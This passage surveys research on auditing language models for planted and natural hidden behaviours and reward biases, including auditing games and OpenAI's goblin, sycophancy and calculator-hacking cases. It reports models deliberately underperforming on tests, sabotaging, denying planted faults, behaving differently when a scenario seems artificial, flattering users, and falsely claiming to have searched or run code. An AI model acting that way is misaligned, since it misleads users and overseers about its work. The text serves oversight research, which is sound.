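Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two audits of the same target and reward the better one. This was harder to exploit, but they found that keeping false alarms low also required targets with nothing planted, which made up half of each training batch in the best version. After training, Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also switched from pressing for confessions to running controlled experiments, which varied one scenario to see how the target's answers changed.

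The improvement carried over to the fine-tuned models in AuditBench. But the measure of audit quality depends on a judge, which can be biased. The audits' realism also remained low for both models, at 14.0 for Haiku and 13.1 for Opus, and a target that detects an artificial scenario may behave differently than it would with real users.

Most auditing games cannot reveal false alarms, because every target has a planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two innocent models among its five. Anthropic had trained the other three to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both innocent models. Two innocent models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still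 clear both a quarter of the time. Auditing is much harder when models conceal what they are doing. In another game, which Kocher and colleagues summarise, auditors tried to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and classified only one correctly.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. AuditBench acknowledges that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. A bias from ordinary training may be spread more thinly. Kocher and colleagues tried to imitate this thinner spread by mixing up to twice as much general text as topic data into the fine-tuning set. Their method still did better than an earlier one that compares activations, but training on a diluted narrow topic differs from learning a habit from millions of varied comparisons.

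A planted behaviour may also be harder to find, because researchers train their targets to deny it, whereas a chatbot that learned flattery from a reward model has usually had no training to hide it. Some planted behaviours may also be weak, so an auditor who finds nothing has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B before testing their own method. They used criteria fixed in advance to judge how clearly each model showed its planted behaviour, and worked with seven. The base models also have faults of their own, and an agent that correctly reports one gets no credit.

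*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check both that a planted behaviour appears and that the model keeps its general abilities. A model that loses these abilities no longer resembles the models that people want to audit. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues and AuditBench reported only how often the behaviour appeared, although the current version of AuditBench also checks for unintended behaviours and damage to instruction following.

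The best way to find out whether a method works on natural behaviours is to try it on some. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that trains only a small, random share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has the tendency, a small share should be enough to bring it out. With $e_p$ for how strongly the behaviour appears after training a share $p$ of the weights, and $e_1$ for the result of training all of them, the measure is

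$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

Kane and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it could not run. Nobody planted this habit. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger it, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours. The same method had separated the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, so in this case a method that worked on planted behaviours also worked on a natural one. However, it needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only test for behaviours that an auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues have also not measured how often it gives a wrong answer.

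## Reward biases found in deployed systems

OpenAI has published accounts of three faults in its training rewards that changed how ChatGPT behaved for users. Nobody planted these faults, so they show how naturally occurring biases are discovered and how a bias in the reward becomes a consistent behavior of the policy.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to a reward:

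1. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time this did not look especially alarming.
2. A few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that most of it came from "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".
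3. Only then did OpenAI examine the rewards. Codex, its coding agent, took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The traffic figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. Part of that gap comes from the instruction in Nerdy's system prompt to use playful language. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure the size of the preference. A reward with no preference would favour the creature words in about half of the datasets by chance.

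The comparison also used ordinary outputs rather than edited pairs. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would have shown whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playfulness of the rest of the response, but OpenAI reports no such test.

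The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins also increased in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, and the next model learns the tic from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

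OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

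A search based on counterfactual pairs could easily have discarded this bias, because its judge might not have objected to the creatures. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was repetition across many conversations, which a judge cannot detect when it reads one pair at a time.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail the cause and the checks that missed the sycophancy.

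The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

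This matters for auditing because a combined reward can have a bias that its main component lacks. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering response and the user-feedback signal adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by

$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 2=-0.4$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is +0.2, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. An auditor who examined only the primary reward model would have found nothing wrong in either case.

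Before the launch, OpenAI ran the update through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | none in the deployment process |

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. Any user preference for flattery would bias both. A judge with the same bias as the reward model has the same defect. Only the expert testers noticed any sign of a problem, and OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts because users responded positively.

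The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early.

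Sycophancy could be suggested as a candidate without an automated search, because researchers had been measuring it for years and OpenAI had discussed the risk for GPT-4o internally. Researchers later found with ARGO that a reward model fitted to ordinary users' choices was mildly sycophantic. This fits OpenAI's explanation but concerns a different model.

### Calculator hacking

In the third case, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forum user Jayjader quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. According to the same passage, this behaviour made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. The fault was in the reward, but apparently not in a learned model of human preferences.

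Calculator hacking is also the only one of the three cases where researchers have tested whether an audit could have caught the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the unreleased model write the next response. They then use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. They report that this method would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release.

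Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour and they ran the test after the fact. The method also did poorly at predicting how often the behaviour would occur later. For GPT-5.4 it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. OpenAI now includes a test for the behaviour in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

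Rare failures are harder to find by simulation. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

An audit's findings also depend on what counts as misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues studied ChatGPT traffic from August 2025 to March 2026 and knew of only one significant new form of misalignment in it, calculator hacking. Goblin metaphors became more common during the same months but were presumably too harmless to count, so auditors using this approach might have read many of them without reporting any.

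### From the reward model to the policy

In all three cases, investigators traced the policy's behaviour back to the reward. Before training, auditors must instead predict the policy's habits from biases in the reward model. Wang and colleagues warn that this may fail, because a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. The text that the reward model favours can be very different from anything the policy would write.

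Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide the mathematics behind that warning. If training reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, with $\beta$ for the strength of the drift penalty, the policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Now suppose that a share $p$ of the starting model's responses to a prompt have some attribute, and that the reward model gives them a bonus $b$ but otherwise scores them like the rest. After training, the share is

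$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

With $b/\beta=3$, the same bonus has very different results:

| Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| one in a billion | one in 50 million |

An attribute that already appears in one out of ten of the model's responses becomes dominant, while one that a chatbot almost never produces, such as triple spacing, stays practically absent. Real training may not reinforce such a rare attribute at all, because the policy earns no reward for text it never samples. An auditor could therefore rank biases by combining the size of the reward bonus with how often the starting model shows the attribute.

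Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction for sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

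For each prompt, the sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change. This result is less surprising because the main test did not train a policy, but selected among responses using the same reward model that supplied the prediction. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, which is consistent with the result.

*BiasReducer* provides more direct evidence of cause. It trained policies from two small language models, once with the original RM-Mistral-7B reward model and once with a version edited to reduce its biases. The edited rewards led to less unnecessary verbosity and less sycophancy, at comparable quality. The change in reward is the likely cause, since that is what differed between the runs. However, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the outputs, and a judge biased toward flattery would understate both the original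 sycophancy and the improvement.

The size of a reward bias's effect on the policy is harder to predict than its direction. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference and measured it in both the reward model and the policy. In 1% of the training examples, a document contained a rare marker, and the feedback favoured responses with an odd pattern, such as a string of emoji. On two datasets, the reward models scored the pattern 0.48 and 0.53 points higher when the marker was present. In the trained policies, the marker raised the pattern's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making it roughly 8% and 13% more likely.

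Chen and colleagues divide the second pair of numbers by the first and conclude that about 17% to 23% of the bias survived training. This calculation is doubtful because the two pairs are on different scales. Under the formula for the ideal policy, a reward difference of 0.48 should shift the log-probability by about $0.48/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the drift penalty, so the ratio measures a loss only if $\beta$ is 1. The experiment does show that a clear preference in a reward model can have a barely visible effect on the policy. The effect also varied between training runs. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents, the researchers could detect 67% of the affected policies on one dataset and 60% on the other.

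In the goblin case, by contrast, a reward preference grew into a habit that users noticed. Two differences between the cases could explain this. The model already occasionally wrote goblin metaphors, particularly when told to be playful, and OpenAI fed its models' outputs back into later training. In the formula, each round of reuse raises $p$ for the next model.

However, the formula can't account for the spread to other prompts. It treats every prompt separately, so under it a reward that applies only with the Nerdy prompt should leave all other responses unchanged. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one can affect the rest. Auditors of the Nerdy reward could have predicted that the Nerdy personality would mention goblins more often, but probably not that a later model that never had the personality would too.

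Biases also interact. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an experiment in which a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened the policy's responses as intended, but the policy became overconfident. Its accuracy stayed steady on multiple-choice questions but fell on free-form answers. An auditor who measured only the length bias and confirmed that the penalty removed it would have expected an improvement.

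Predicting such effects would require measuring what training selects for as it runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for this. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is by how much each training pressure contributes.

### Biases that nobody reported

Published cases are skewed toward biases that users can easily notice. "Goblin" is an unusual word and easy to count, and the flattery was blatant enough to show within a weekend. A reward for invented details, like the one Wang and colleagues found in Skywork-V2-8B, would produce answers that most readers accept without checking, so few would complain. The three cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many biases went unnoticed, or to compare developers, since all three come from one company.

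It is also uncertain whether an audit of the rewards would have caught these faults in advance. Codex already had the words to look for when it compared the outputs. Without them, an auditor could have used a program to compare word counts in high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. "Goblin" might have stood out, but only if the auditor had used the Nerdy prompt and thought a harmless word worth reporting. For GPT-4o, a standard sycophancy test on the combined reward would have had a good chance of catching the fault, provided the judge did not rate flattery as highly as the users did. To find out, developers would need auditors who do not know what went wrong to test the old reward models. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and the GPT-4o update report no such test.
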